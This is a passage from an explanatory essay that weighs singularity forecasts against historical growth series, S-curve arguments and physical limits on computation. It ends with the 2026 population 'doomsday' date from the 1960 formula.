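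The more serious difficulty is that a model with only one variable has trouble reproducing the steady growth of recent decades. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that growth over the last half-century has been far slower than the long-run trend implied. Roodman agrees that the explosion is implausible as a literal forecast, but he doesn't think this is enough to reject the model. He suggests that a model with several variables might reproduce recent growth better.

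Roodman also tested a version of the model with natural resources that the economy can use up. In this version, output no longer becomes infinite, but an explosion can turn into a collapse. He therefore reads his result as a sign of instability, and thinks the long record gives little reason to treat the steady growth of the last two centuries as normal for the world economy. Vox quotes him as saying that if the patterns of history continue, some sort of economic explosion will happen again, with AI as its most plausible cause, and that it "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big".

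The mention of AI connects his result to Kremer's mechanism. Kremer's loop weakened when higher incomes stopped leading people to have more children. If machines can do research, an economy can again turn extra output into extra inventors by buying more computers. The historical series makes a return to accelerating growth look less strange, but it doesn't show that machine research would cause one, since no earlier economy had such machines.

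### Turning points that come closer together

The longest series are lists of turning points, such as the first cells, the first stone tools and the invention of printing. They begin billions of years before humans existed, and writers use them to measure the time between each turning point and the next.

Suppose every gap is shorter than the one before by the same factor, α. The gaps then add up to a finite total, just as Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings did. If the latest gap lasted L years, the time left after it ends is

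L/α + L/α² + L/α³ + ... = L/(α − 1)

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins published a series of this kind in 1983. He called his turning points "mindsteps", changes in people's picture of the world brought on by inventions such as writing, printing and the telescope. His equation put the next mindsteps in 2021, 2045 and 2051, and the limit of the series in 2053. The gaps between the three mindsteps are 24 and 6 years, so α is 4, and the series reaches its limit 6/(4 − 1) = 2 years after 2051.

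Anyone who draws up such a list can choose the events that suit the theory. The physicist Theodore Modis tried to avoid this in 2002 by collecting lists that other people had made, including one by the astronomer Carl Sagan and one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Where several lists had events close together in time, he merged them into one milestone, and he ended up with 28, from the Big Bang to the end of the twentieth century. He assumed all the milestones were equally important, so a shorter gap between them meant faster change. He fitted an S-curve to the milestones, so he didn't conclude that a singularity was coming.

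Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion from much the same material. In *The Singularity Is Near*, a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" plots the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie near a straight line. An event ten times closer to the present was followed by a gap roughly ten times shorter.

A line like this can't give a date for the singularity, because Kurzweil measures time back from the present. The gaps between milestones therefore shrink to nothing at the present, whichever year the chart is drawn. His date of 2045 comes from the price of computing. To get a date from the milestones themselves, someone has to estimate the end point from the data rather than fix it at the present.

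The Russian physicist Alexander Panov did this with a list of about twenty turning points that he compiled himself, starting with the origin of life about 4 billion years ago. He found that each phase was shorter than the one before by a factor of about 2.67. Dividing 4 billion years by 2.67 gives 1.5 billion, roughly when Panov dates the rise of complex cells. Dividing again gives about 560 million, close to the sudden appearance of many kinds of animals in the Cambrian period. After 19 divisions, the result is about 30 years.

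Panov's own fit put the limit of the series at about 2004. Life and then civilisation had got through one crisis after another by changing faster. Panov argued that this pattern must end near the limit and that history would then have to follow some other rule, so he didn't expect change to become infinitely rapid.

In 2018, Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, re-analysed both lists. He turned each gap into a rate, the number of turning points per year, and looked for the formula that fitted best. With t as the year, the results were approximately

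- 2.05/(2029 − t)^1.003 for the milestones of Modis and Kurzweil
- 1.89/(2027 − t)^1.01 for Panov's list

According to the first formula, turning points occurred about every 500 years around the year 1029 and about every 50 years around 1929. The gap is always close to half the time left before the singularity. Korotayev was struck by the resemblance to the population formula of 1960, which has an exponent of 0.99 and gives an infinite population in late 2026. He took the agreement between the three series as evidence of a general law governing the growth of complexity on Earth.

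The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Any list whose gaps shrink by a constant factor will give an exponent near 1, because each gap is then the same fraction of the time remaining. An exponent near 1 is therefore Panov's finding in a different form. The compilers also drew on the same textbook history of life and civilisation, and the gaps would shrink too if they remembered recent events more readily than ancient ones.

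The end date depends almost entirely on the last few entries, because moving it by twenty years makes no visible difference to a gap of a hundred million years but a large difference to a gap of forty years. Panov got 2004 and Korotayev got 2027 from essentially the same list, so a precise match with the population formula could easily be luck.

Korotayev interprets the date in the late 2020s as an inflection point. The pace of change would peak around then and decline over the long term, as the growth rate of the world's population has done since the late 1960s. He doesn't expect technology to undergo the acceleration by many orders of magnitude that Kurzweil's reading would suggest.

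## The view that growth levels off

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that exponential growth in a finite world has to slow down eventually. Kurzweil expects this to happen so long after the singularity that it makes no practical difference. His critics think the slowdown is close or has already begun.

People who expect growth to level off can point to many precedents. The number of rabbits in a fenced field, sales of a new product and a country's oil production all grow exponentially at first, then slow as grass, customers or oil run short. Growth along such an S-curve is fastest in the middle, so people living near the midpoint would see faster change than any earlier generation and only acceleration in their past. People who expect a plateau and people who expect a singularity would therefore both expect rapid change today.

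### Modis and the peak of change

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that the speed of all natural growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. This rule gives the logistic curve and applies when something multiplies while competing for a limited resource. Modis thinks complexity grows this way too, because too much of it makes a system less able to survive.

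In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) tested the idea on the 28 milestones he had merged from 13 lists. On his measure, a milestone followed by a 50-year gap brought twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap.

Modis then fitted two curves to the results. In the first, each milestone brings about 2.13 times as much change as the last, so the gaps between milestones shrink by that factor. He calls this the exponential fit, but in calendar time it has a finite-time singularity, like Panov's series. The second curve is the slope of a logistic, a bell-shaped curve that peaked around 1990.

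Modis reports confidence levels of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential. The 30% means that if the exponential pattern were true, random errors would produce a fit at least this bad about 30% of the time, which is far too often to rule it out. These levels are not the chances that each curve is right. The two curves differ mostly over the last few milestones, and Modis supplied most of the twentieth-century dates himself because the other lists neglected that century.

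The forecasts were a better test. In the 2012 version, the exponential fit put new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022, which didn't happen. The logistic fit put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast. The gaps between the last five milestones on his new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The latest gap is the shortest, so by his own measure change hasn't started to slow. He expects the next cluster of breakthroughs around 2050 and thinks it will add less change than AI. If he is right, the first gap longer than the one before it will begin in 2050 and last until at least 2077.

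Modis also suggests that the peak in change results from an earlier peak in population growth. In his fit, the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak in change, and a newborn takes roughly that long to start contributing. This resembles Kremer's link between people and ideas, and the link would no longer hold if machines did the research.

In his 2012 chapter, Modis raised the possibility that the acceleration is an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. If so, his milestones would not be evidence for a peak either.

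### Can anyone estimate the ceiling?

Someone who knows that growth is logistic still has to work out where it will stop. Modis calculates that an exponential is 15% above the matching S-curve once the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling. At that point the two curves are clearly different, and the ceiling is a little over seven times the current level. He concludes that growth that has begun to seriously affect society has room for only another 7- to 14-fold increase.

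The first half of this argument gives only a minimum for the ceiling, because if nobody can yet see a gap of 15%, the ceiling must be at least seven times the current level but could be a million times higher. To get a maximum, Modis adds that a process below about 10% of its final size can't have a serious impact on society, just as a rabbit can still eat a tree seedling. He supports this analogy with the cases of US oil production, Moore's law and world population.

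It is hard to tell from early data where a logistic curve will level off. For example, two curves can both start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 0.1 per year, even though one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 100,000.

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 7.34 | 7.39 |
| 40 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| 60 | 288 | 402 |
| 80 | 749 | 2,895 |
| 120 | 994 | 61,942 |

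After 40 years, both quantities have grown more than fiftyfold, but the curves are still only about 5% apart. An observer whose measurements were off by 5% couldn't tell which curve the growth was following, even though one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other.

The logistic curves that Modis fitted to world population have very different ceilings depending on the period they cover. The curve fitted to figures since 1950 reaches around 9 billion by 2040 and is then close to levelling off. The curve fitted to figures since the time of Christ reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around the year 2700, nearly 200 times as high. Modis put the uncertainty on that ceiling at up to 75% either way, but even the bottom of that range is about 440 billion. On the longer curve, the population in 2000 was less than 1% of its final size, and humanity had already had a serious impact.

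Modis also estimated in 2005 that US internet use had reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. More than 90% of Americans are now online. He had allowed that new S-curves could start after a lull, as Kurzweil does for computing hardware, but he adds that such a chain of curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which also flattens. He may be right, but then the forecaster has to estimate the larger curve's ceiling, which is just as hard.

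Forecasters do better by identifying what will limit growth than by fitting a curve. Internet use, for example, can't exceed 100% of a country's population. It is much less clear what resource would limit technology as a whole.

### Huebner's count of innovations

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, by the physicist Huebner (2005), put the peak more than a century earlier than Modis did. Huebner took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided each year's count by the world's population. A smooth curve through the results peaks in 1873. Patents granted to US residents per head of the US population peaked in 1916.

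Huebner calculated from his curve that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. His economic limit is the point beyond which inventions aren't worth their cost. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States, for example, but nobody would pay for it. He counts every important development equally, so the remaining 15% amounts to only about 1,300 more in the rest of history.

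Critics mostly attacked the list. Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprint of a *New Scientist* article, quotes one who called it arbitrary, with "no basis as a measure of innovation". The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, also quoted there, preferred to track capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computing, and said that only some had grown exponentially.

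Huebner had already argued that his list favored recent decades. It has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, and removing minor improvements like these would make the decline steeper. This is a fair answer to the objection that the list leaves out recent work, but it doesn't justify counting a shuttle mission and a fundamental invention equally.

Huebner's numbers have some independent support. Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between his counts and those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Both counts, however, depend on which achievements people chose to record. The patent figures avoid that problem, but patent law changed a lot over the period. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting*, the patent rate recovered between 1985 and 1999 from half its peak to three-quarters, which is hard to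 reconcile with a bell curve in its final decline.

The larger problem is that Huebner divides the number of innovations by population. He himself says that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, and that the rate per person fell only because population grew faster. Technology advances with the total number of innovations, so progress can speed up while the number per person falls. His result is better evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find than that they are about to run out.

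Huebner also considered whether the limit is the human brain rather than technology, and he listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again. If the brain is the limit, the decline since 1873 cannot be used to predict what machines could discover.

### The complexity brake

In 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that one problem would keep getting harder. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get the software for human-level AI. Researchers could understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch.

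Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding of the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively. They expected progress to slow instead, because closer study keeps uncovering more variation between neurons. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them saying the task "is getting harder as we learn more". They called this the complexity brake.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't be as complicated as they supposed, because its design has to fit in the genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million after compression. That is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so he concluded that the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns many times, and that researchers would only need to understand those patterns.

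This is a good argument against the idea that every circuit needs its own explanation. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and much of an adult brain's structure comes from experience, which isn't in the genome. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) gave a different answer, arguing that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. That would avoid the brake, provided the scan captured everything that matters.

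So far, AI has mostly advanced by the third route, with language models that even their developers don't fully understand. Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience, but they tied AI's progress to it too closely.

Growth can also slow without ever reaching a limit. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their conclusion that a singularity "might one day occur", though only after a very long time. Problems that get harder lower the exponent p in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. If p falls to ½, the percentage growth rate keeps shrinking, but A still passes every level eventually.

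### Cheap computing in an ordinary economy

In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), accepted that computers might keep improving but asked how much difference this would make to everything else. He argued that technical progress outside computing and communications had slowed to a crawl. Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him in Australia, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. When he republished the review in 2012, in *Singularity review repost*, he saw little need to change it.

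If computing power doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in twenty. Quiggin saw two possible results. Computers might do mostly what they do now, at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carries on as before. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, as they did with photography and music, and those industries would then improve as fast as computing.

Which happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how strongly purchases rise when the price falls. If demand has a constant elasticity ε, then

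spending on computing is proportional to price^(1 − ε)

Suppose the price of computing falls by a factor of 1,000. If ε = 1.5, spending on computing rises about 32-fold. If ε = 0.5, people buy about 32 times as much but spend only about 1/32 as much. Spending stays the same only if ε is exactly 1.

A sector's contribution to economic growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. Quiggin says productivity growth in digital communications jumped to 70% a year around 1990. At that rate, a sector that makes up 5% of the economy adds 3.5 percentage points to overall growth, while one that makes up 0.1% adds 0.07. Computing can therefore improve as fast as Kurzweil expects and still contribute less to overall growth each year, if its share of the economy shrinks fast enough.

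Quiggin first made the argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), where he guessed that the elasticity was a little above 1. He suggested it might stay near 1 if most problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements in accuracy take exponentially more computing.

An article in TCS Daily (2005) drew a much bolder conclusion from Kurzweil's book: if innovation doubled every decade, productivity growth should too, so growth of 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 would become 7% in the next. American productivity growth slowed instead, which fits Quiggin's first possibility better.

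Quiggin didn't rule out the second possibility. He thought a few years of growth at 70% would make most economic calculations irrelevant, and that even a small chance of this was worth planning for. AI makes the possibility more plausible than it was in 2005, because machines that could do most people's jobs would create demand for computing in every industry that employs people.

### How long a plateau could last

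In his 2009 paper *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sorts humanity's possible long-term futures into four groups. Humanity could go extinct, civilisation could repeatedly collapse and recover, progress could level off at or somewhat above today's level, or humanity could reach a "posthuman" condition. He defines this condition by thresholds such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years.

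An S-curve doesn't necessarily lead to a plateau in Bostrom's sense, because a curve that flattens at a high enough level counts as posthumanity. Modis's 1.75 trillion people would pass his population threshold for posthumanity.

Bostrom argues that a lasting plateau becomes less likely the longer the period considered. Extinction is permanent, and a civilisation that survives has many chances to make a breakthrough. If the combined chance of extinction or a breakthrough were 5% per century, the plateau would have a 60% chance of lasting a thousand years but only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten thousand.

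This depends on the chance of leaving the plateau in any given century staying well above zero. If that chance started at 5% but halved every century, because people had tried the promising ideas and made themselves safer, the plateau would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever. Bostrom doubts that progress would stop so completely while people continued to do research, but Huebner's economic limit is a reason to think it might.

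The argument is also of little use for predicting the coming decades. A plateau from 2030 to 2500 would be short by Bostrom's standards but long enough to prove Kurzweil wrong about 2045.

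## Intelligence in the far future of the universe, and what physics allows

Modis and Huebner looked for a limit to growth in historical records. Physics offers a more direct way to find one, because thinking requires energy, matter and somewhere to put waste heat, and physicists can estimate how much of each the universe provides. Several writers have considered how intelligence might grow through to the end of the universe, and some concluded that its growth never has to stop.

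### The Omega Point

The French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave a religious version in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, shortly after his death. He believed that matter becomes more complex over time and that consciousness deepens with it. The Earth acquired a layer of life and then a layer of thought, which he called the noosphere. He thought that because the Earth is limited in size, people who multiply and communicate are bound to press closer together. He expected their minds to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

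Teilhard explained the trend by a "radial" energy that draws matter towards greater complexity, alongside the energy that physicists measure. Nobody has detected this radial energy. He also gave no unit of complexity and no rate of growth, so his trend cannot be checked against a growth curve.

The physicist Frank Tipler kept the name and tried to turn the idea into cosmology. He argued that minds could have infinitely many thoughts in a finite time if the universe stopped expanding and collapsed in a Big Crunch. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the physicist David Deutsch's summary that such a universe would have a limited size and lifespan but no limit on memory, computing steps or usable energy.

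A mailing-list post called *Entropy in an open universe* explains how a computer could perform infinitely many steps before a shrinking universe ends. As the universe shrinks, light takes less and less time to cross it, so a beam could circle it infinitely many times. Minds running on a computer that sent signals this way would experience endless time.

Shrinking alone isn't enough to keep distant regions of the universe in contact. The equations for the simplest closed universe, given in the physicist Freeman Dyson's *Time Without End* (1979), imply that a beam of light leaving at the Big Bang goes round exactly once before the Crunch. Tipler therefore needed intelligent life to maintain contact by steering the collapse, making the universe shrink faster in some directions than in others. Dyson thought that a closed universe offered "no escape from frying", but he wondered whether a technological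 fix could break it open so that part of it would expand forever.

In 1998, two teams of astronomers reported that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected, which implied that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The collapse that Tipler needed now looks unlikely. It remains possible because dark energy is thought to cause the acceleration, and nobody knows what dark energy is or whether its strength will change. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) notes that the fate of intelligence depends on the nature of dark energy, and that life eventually dies out in most of the competing models.

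### Thinking forever on a finite store of energy

Dyson preferred a universe that expands forever, although its stars burn out and everything gets colder. He assumed that a mind depends on how its matter is arranged, so it could run on another material. He also assumed that if a living creature and its surroundings were copied at half the temperature, the copy would have exactly the same experiences at half the speed.

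A person gives off about 200 watts at about 300 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and Dyson assumed that a moment of consciousness lasts a second, so each moment uses 200 joules. On his assumptions, power use is proportional to the square of the temperature. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of space today, the same person would think 100 times more slowly but use 10,000 times less power, so each moment would use 2 joules.

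The difficulty is that as a mind cools, the most waste heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than its power use does. A mind that kept cooling without hibernating would eventually produce more heat than it could radiate. Dyson proposed that the mind wake for a shrinking fraction of the time and keep radiating heat while it sleeps.

Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, restate the mathematics before attacking it. Let the waking temperature fall as 1/t^q, where t is time, and let the fraction of time spent awake fall in proportion to it. Then

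experience accumulates at a rate proportional to 1/t^(2q)

energy runs down at a rate proportional to 1/t^(3q)

Total experience grows without limit if q is at most 1/2, and total energy use stays finite if q is above 1/3, so both hold when q is above 1/3 and at most 1/2. The totals below are for q = 0.4, with both rates equal to 1 at time 1.

| Time | Experience so far | Energy used so far |
|---|---|---|
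| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 100,000 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 10 billion | 495 | 4.95 |

The total energy used never reaches 5, while the total experience grows without limit. Dyson concluded that, if his scaling assumption was right, life could continue forever on a finite store of energy.

The scheme works only if the temperature keeps falling, which it cannot do forever if the accelerating expansion discovered in 1998 continues. An accelerating universe has a horizon, from beyond which nothing can ever reach an observer, and theory predicts that the horizon emits faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins. A mind could get colder than that only by running a refrigerator, which itself takes energy. Every thought therefore requires some minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

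Krauss and Starkman also argued that Dyson's scheme would fail in any universe that expands forever. A sleeping mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. Collecting more energy doesn't help, because they calculated that a civilisation can recover only a finite amount, even from an infinite universe. A finite memory also fills up, so the mind must erase something to keep having new thoughts. Each erasure gives off heat and leaves the system in a lower energy state, and a finite system has only a finite number of lower states available.

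Dyson answered that the core of his argument still holds if the minds run on analog computers, which work with continuous quantities instead of digits. *The Beginning and the End* cites Dyson's own point that his scheme doesn't work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The temperature floor seems the strongest objection, because it depends on a measured fact about the universe and needs no assumptions about clocks. But it refutes only the claim that minds could last forever. Krauss and Starkman accept that beings who used as much energy as we do could, in principle, last for more than 10^50 years.

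### Waiting for a colder universe

The minimum price of a thought comes from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer discovered. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the basic laws of motion never turn two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, the result is heat.

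Landauer's principle doesn't apply to steps that a computer could run backwards. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that any computation can consist entirely of such steps, so in principle computing has no minimum energy requirement. In practice, machines make errors, and correcting an error means erasing a bit, which uses energy.

The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits in a colder universe. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that advanced civilisations may be waiting for the universe to cool. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through a hot summer. The cosmic background radiation will reach its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, and a joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as today. Converting the Earth's mass to energy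 at that point would power more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe now.

The hypothesis was meant to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a universe old enough for many civilisations shows no sign of any. It requires very good coordination, since one impatient group could use up the resources or reveal itself. Sandberg and colleagues reply that an old civilisation might enforce the waiting throughout its territory.

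Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but deny that it gives anyone a reason to wait now. The original argument assumes that the waste from computing has to go into the background radiation, but a civilisation can also use the universe's many hot and cold objects. It can run an engine on the heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one, use the work to clear its memory, and put the waste into the cold object. It can keep doing this until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far apart the temperatures were at the start, not on the temperature of the sky.

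Waiting starts to pay only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has run all of it down to a single temperature. The number of erasures still available is then proportional to

R − 1 − ln R

where R is how many times warmer the matter is than the sky. For R = 2 this comes to 0.31, and for R = 1,000 it comes to 992, so patience at that stage multiplies the result by about 3,200. Until then, Bennett and colleagues argue, the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible. If they are right, physics gives an ambitious civilisation no reason to pause its growth, and the Fermi paradox needs another explanation.

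### Spreading through space

Kurzweil expects intelligence to expand outwards. In his 2005 book he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to where information is stored and processed. This happens in atoms and molecules in the first epoch, in DNA in the second, in brains in the third and in technology in the fourth. In the fifth, which begins with the singularity, human minds merge with machines. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the matter and energy around it and the universe "wakes up". The scheme extends his law of accelerating returns to the whole cosmos.

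The sixth epoch can't continue the acceleration of the earlier ones unless someone finds a way around the speed of light, and Kurzweil accepts that its pace depends on this. A civilisation that spreads at a steady speed in every direction occupies a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of the elapsed time. This growth is slower than exponential, with p = 2/3 in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. After 100 years the volume is growing by 3% a year, and after 1,000 years by 0.3%. A sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years would take at least another 260 years to double in volume.

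Even this growth comes to an end, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a large cluster of galaxies, 100 megaparsecs (about 330 million light-years) in size, contains 3.3 × 10^47 kilograms of matter of all kinds. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach 2.3 × 10^52 kilograms, which is about 70,000 times as much, or 16 doublings. For a civilisation that already controlled such a cluster, the rest of the reachable universe would supply only 16 years of growth at one doubling a year, and collecting it would take billions of years.

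### One kilogram of matter

If expanding through space is slow, a civilisation could instead try to get more computing out of the matter it already has. Lloyd calculated how much there is to get. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another at most

2E/(πħ)

times a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. One kilogram of matter, converted completely into energy, is 9 × 10^16 joules. A one-kilogram computer could therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. In a volume of one litre it could hold about 10^31 bits.

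Lloyd calls this machine the "ultimate laptop" and doesn't expect anyone to build it. Its memory would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. Even if it made only one error in every 10 billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the Sun puts out. He also gives a lower figure of about 10^40 operations a second for a kilogram of ordinary matter in which every atom stores a bit.

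Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. If we treat it as a one-kilogram computer, its speed would have to double 81 times to reach Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter and 117 times to reach his figure for the ultimate laptop. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months, that would take 108 and 156 years, respectively. The true gaps are somewhat smaller, because a single 8-bit calculation involves many of the elementary operations that Lloyd counts.

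The futurist John Smart's 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis* proposes that a universal process of development leads all advanced civilisations into "inner space", where they do more and more with less space, time, energy and matter. Messerly (2016), in *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”*, says they would end up in something like a black hole and vanish from our view, which would solve the Fermi paradox. Smart restates the hypothesis in *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021) and adds that a black-hole-like domain might connect a civilisation almost instantly with all the others that had done the same, so that they could compare what they had learned.

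Computers have become much smaller and denser, so Smart is extending a real trend. It is less clear that the trend should end in a black hole. Lloyd worked out what would happen to his laptop if someone squeezed it that far:

| | One litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Memory in bits | 2 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^16 |

Compressing the computer into a black hole wouldn't make it faster, because the speed limit depends only on energy, and would destroy nearly all its memory. But signals would cross it in about the time it takes to flip one bit, which helps with problems that have to be solved one step after another. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds, after roughly 10^32 operations. Lloyd's ordinary matter would do as many in a hundred-millionth of a second and keep running. Larger black holes last far longer,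 but physicists don't yet have the theory needed to tell whether anyone could program one or read the answer.

The weakest part of Smart's hypothesis is its claim to cover all civilisations. A dense computer still needs energy and cooling, so its owners have no reason to leave the stars unused. Sandberg and colleagues point out that any explanation of this kind fails if a single civilisation, or even a group within one, behaves differently.

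### A limit for the whole future

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) calculated an upper limit on how much computing any civilisation could ever do. They imagined one that sends out machines in every direction at close to the speed of light. The machines copy themselves, turn the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. The expansion of space weakens the beams on the way, and radiation from anything more than halfway to the horizon never gets back. The civilisation collects at most 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Dividing this by Landauer's minimum energy per bit, at the lowest temperature the universe will reach, gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

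"Universal Limits on Computation" (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) concludes that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years, because the accelerating expansion of the universe limits the information any observer can process to about 1.35 × 10^120 bits. The 600-year figure fits a simple calculation, since 1.35 × 10^120 is about 2^399, and 399 doublings at 18 months each take 599 years. That calculation starts from a single bit, but an H100 GPU running for a year already performs about 2^77 operations. Starting from there leaves 322 doublings, or about 480 years.

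The limit depends on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate at its present strength, and on minds having to use energy for every bit they process. It is also very generous, because it counts distant galaxies as fuel. Turning them into fuel would take billions of years, but repeated doubling would use up that fuel in centuries. Exponential growth must therefore fail much sooner, for some more ordinary reason.

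### From a data centre to the Sun

The Sun's energy is a more useful yardstick, since a civilisation could collect it without leaving the solar system. Suppose a large data centre draws one gigawatt and contains a million chips like the H100, each using a kilowatt, including its share of cooling. Together they perform 4 × 10^21 operations a second, or 4 × 10^12 per joule.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum allows 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If each operation erases one bit, the gap is

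| | Data centre | Sun at the Landauer limit | Ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power in watts | 10^9 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^17 | 58.4 |
| Operations per joule | 4 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 8.7 × 10^7 | 26.4 |
| Operations per second | 4 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^47 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 84.8 |

At one doubling a year, the gap would take about 85 years to close. Most of the doublings come from extra power, and fewer than a third from better chips. The result isn't very sensitive to the assumptions. If a real chip erases a thousand bits for each operation, the data centre is already ten doublings closer, and the gap closes in 75 years. If computers could avoid most erasures by running reversible steps, they could exceed the figure in the table. Growth with p = 2, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, would close the gap in less than two years if nothing slowed it down.

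Machines that used the Sun's whole output would have to radiate it away as heat. To do so at room temperature, they would need a surface as large as a sphere around the Sun at 1.7 times the Earth's distance. Building that would take mining and construction on the scale of planets, and nobody knows whether such work could double every year.

After the 85th doubling, the speed of light would prevent growth at that pace. The next doubling would need a second Sun, and the nearest star is more than four light-years away. Ten more doublings would need a thousand Suns within ten years, but only about a dozen stars lie within ten light-years, most of them much dimmer than ours. From then on, a civilisation with no efficiency improvements left could grow no faster than the cube of time.

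Endless exponential growth is therefore impossible under the known laws of physics, and at a doubling every year or two it would have to end within a few centuries at most. This does little to help predict when growth will slow. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, separates tight limits, which are close to what engineers can do, from loose ones, and notes that engineers have found ways around some limits. The Sun's output is a very loose limit, since it leaves room for computing to grow by a factor of about 10^25. If machine intelligence were to level off near today's abilities, the cause would have to be something else, such as the methods or data that researchers use to train it.

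## Does the historical record show a run towards a singularity?

We can't predict what will happen this century from physical limits, because they are too far away. The case for a calculated date for a singularity therefore depends on the historical record, and one of the calculated dates has now passed.

### The day the population was due to become infinite

The 1960 formula predicted that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* describes a "Doomsday Conference" held in Vienna on that date, when about 8.3 billion people were alive. The formula had been badly wrong for years by then. For 2023 it gives 46.9 billion, but the real figure was 8.06 billion.

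von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday* claimed only that the population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Growth departed from that pattern long before 2026, so an uneventful Friday doesn't refute the paper. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who found that the real population began to lag behind the formula around 1993. Willms' *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has the population still ahead of the formula in 1994. The disagreement is tiny, since the formula gives 5.64 billion for 1994, within about 1% of the actual number.

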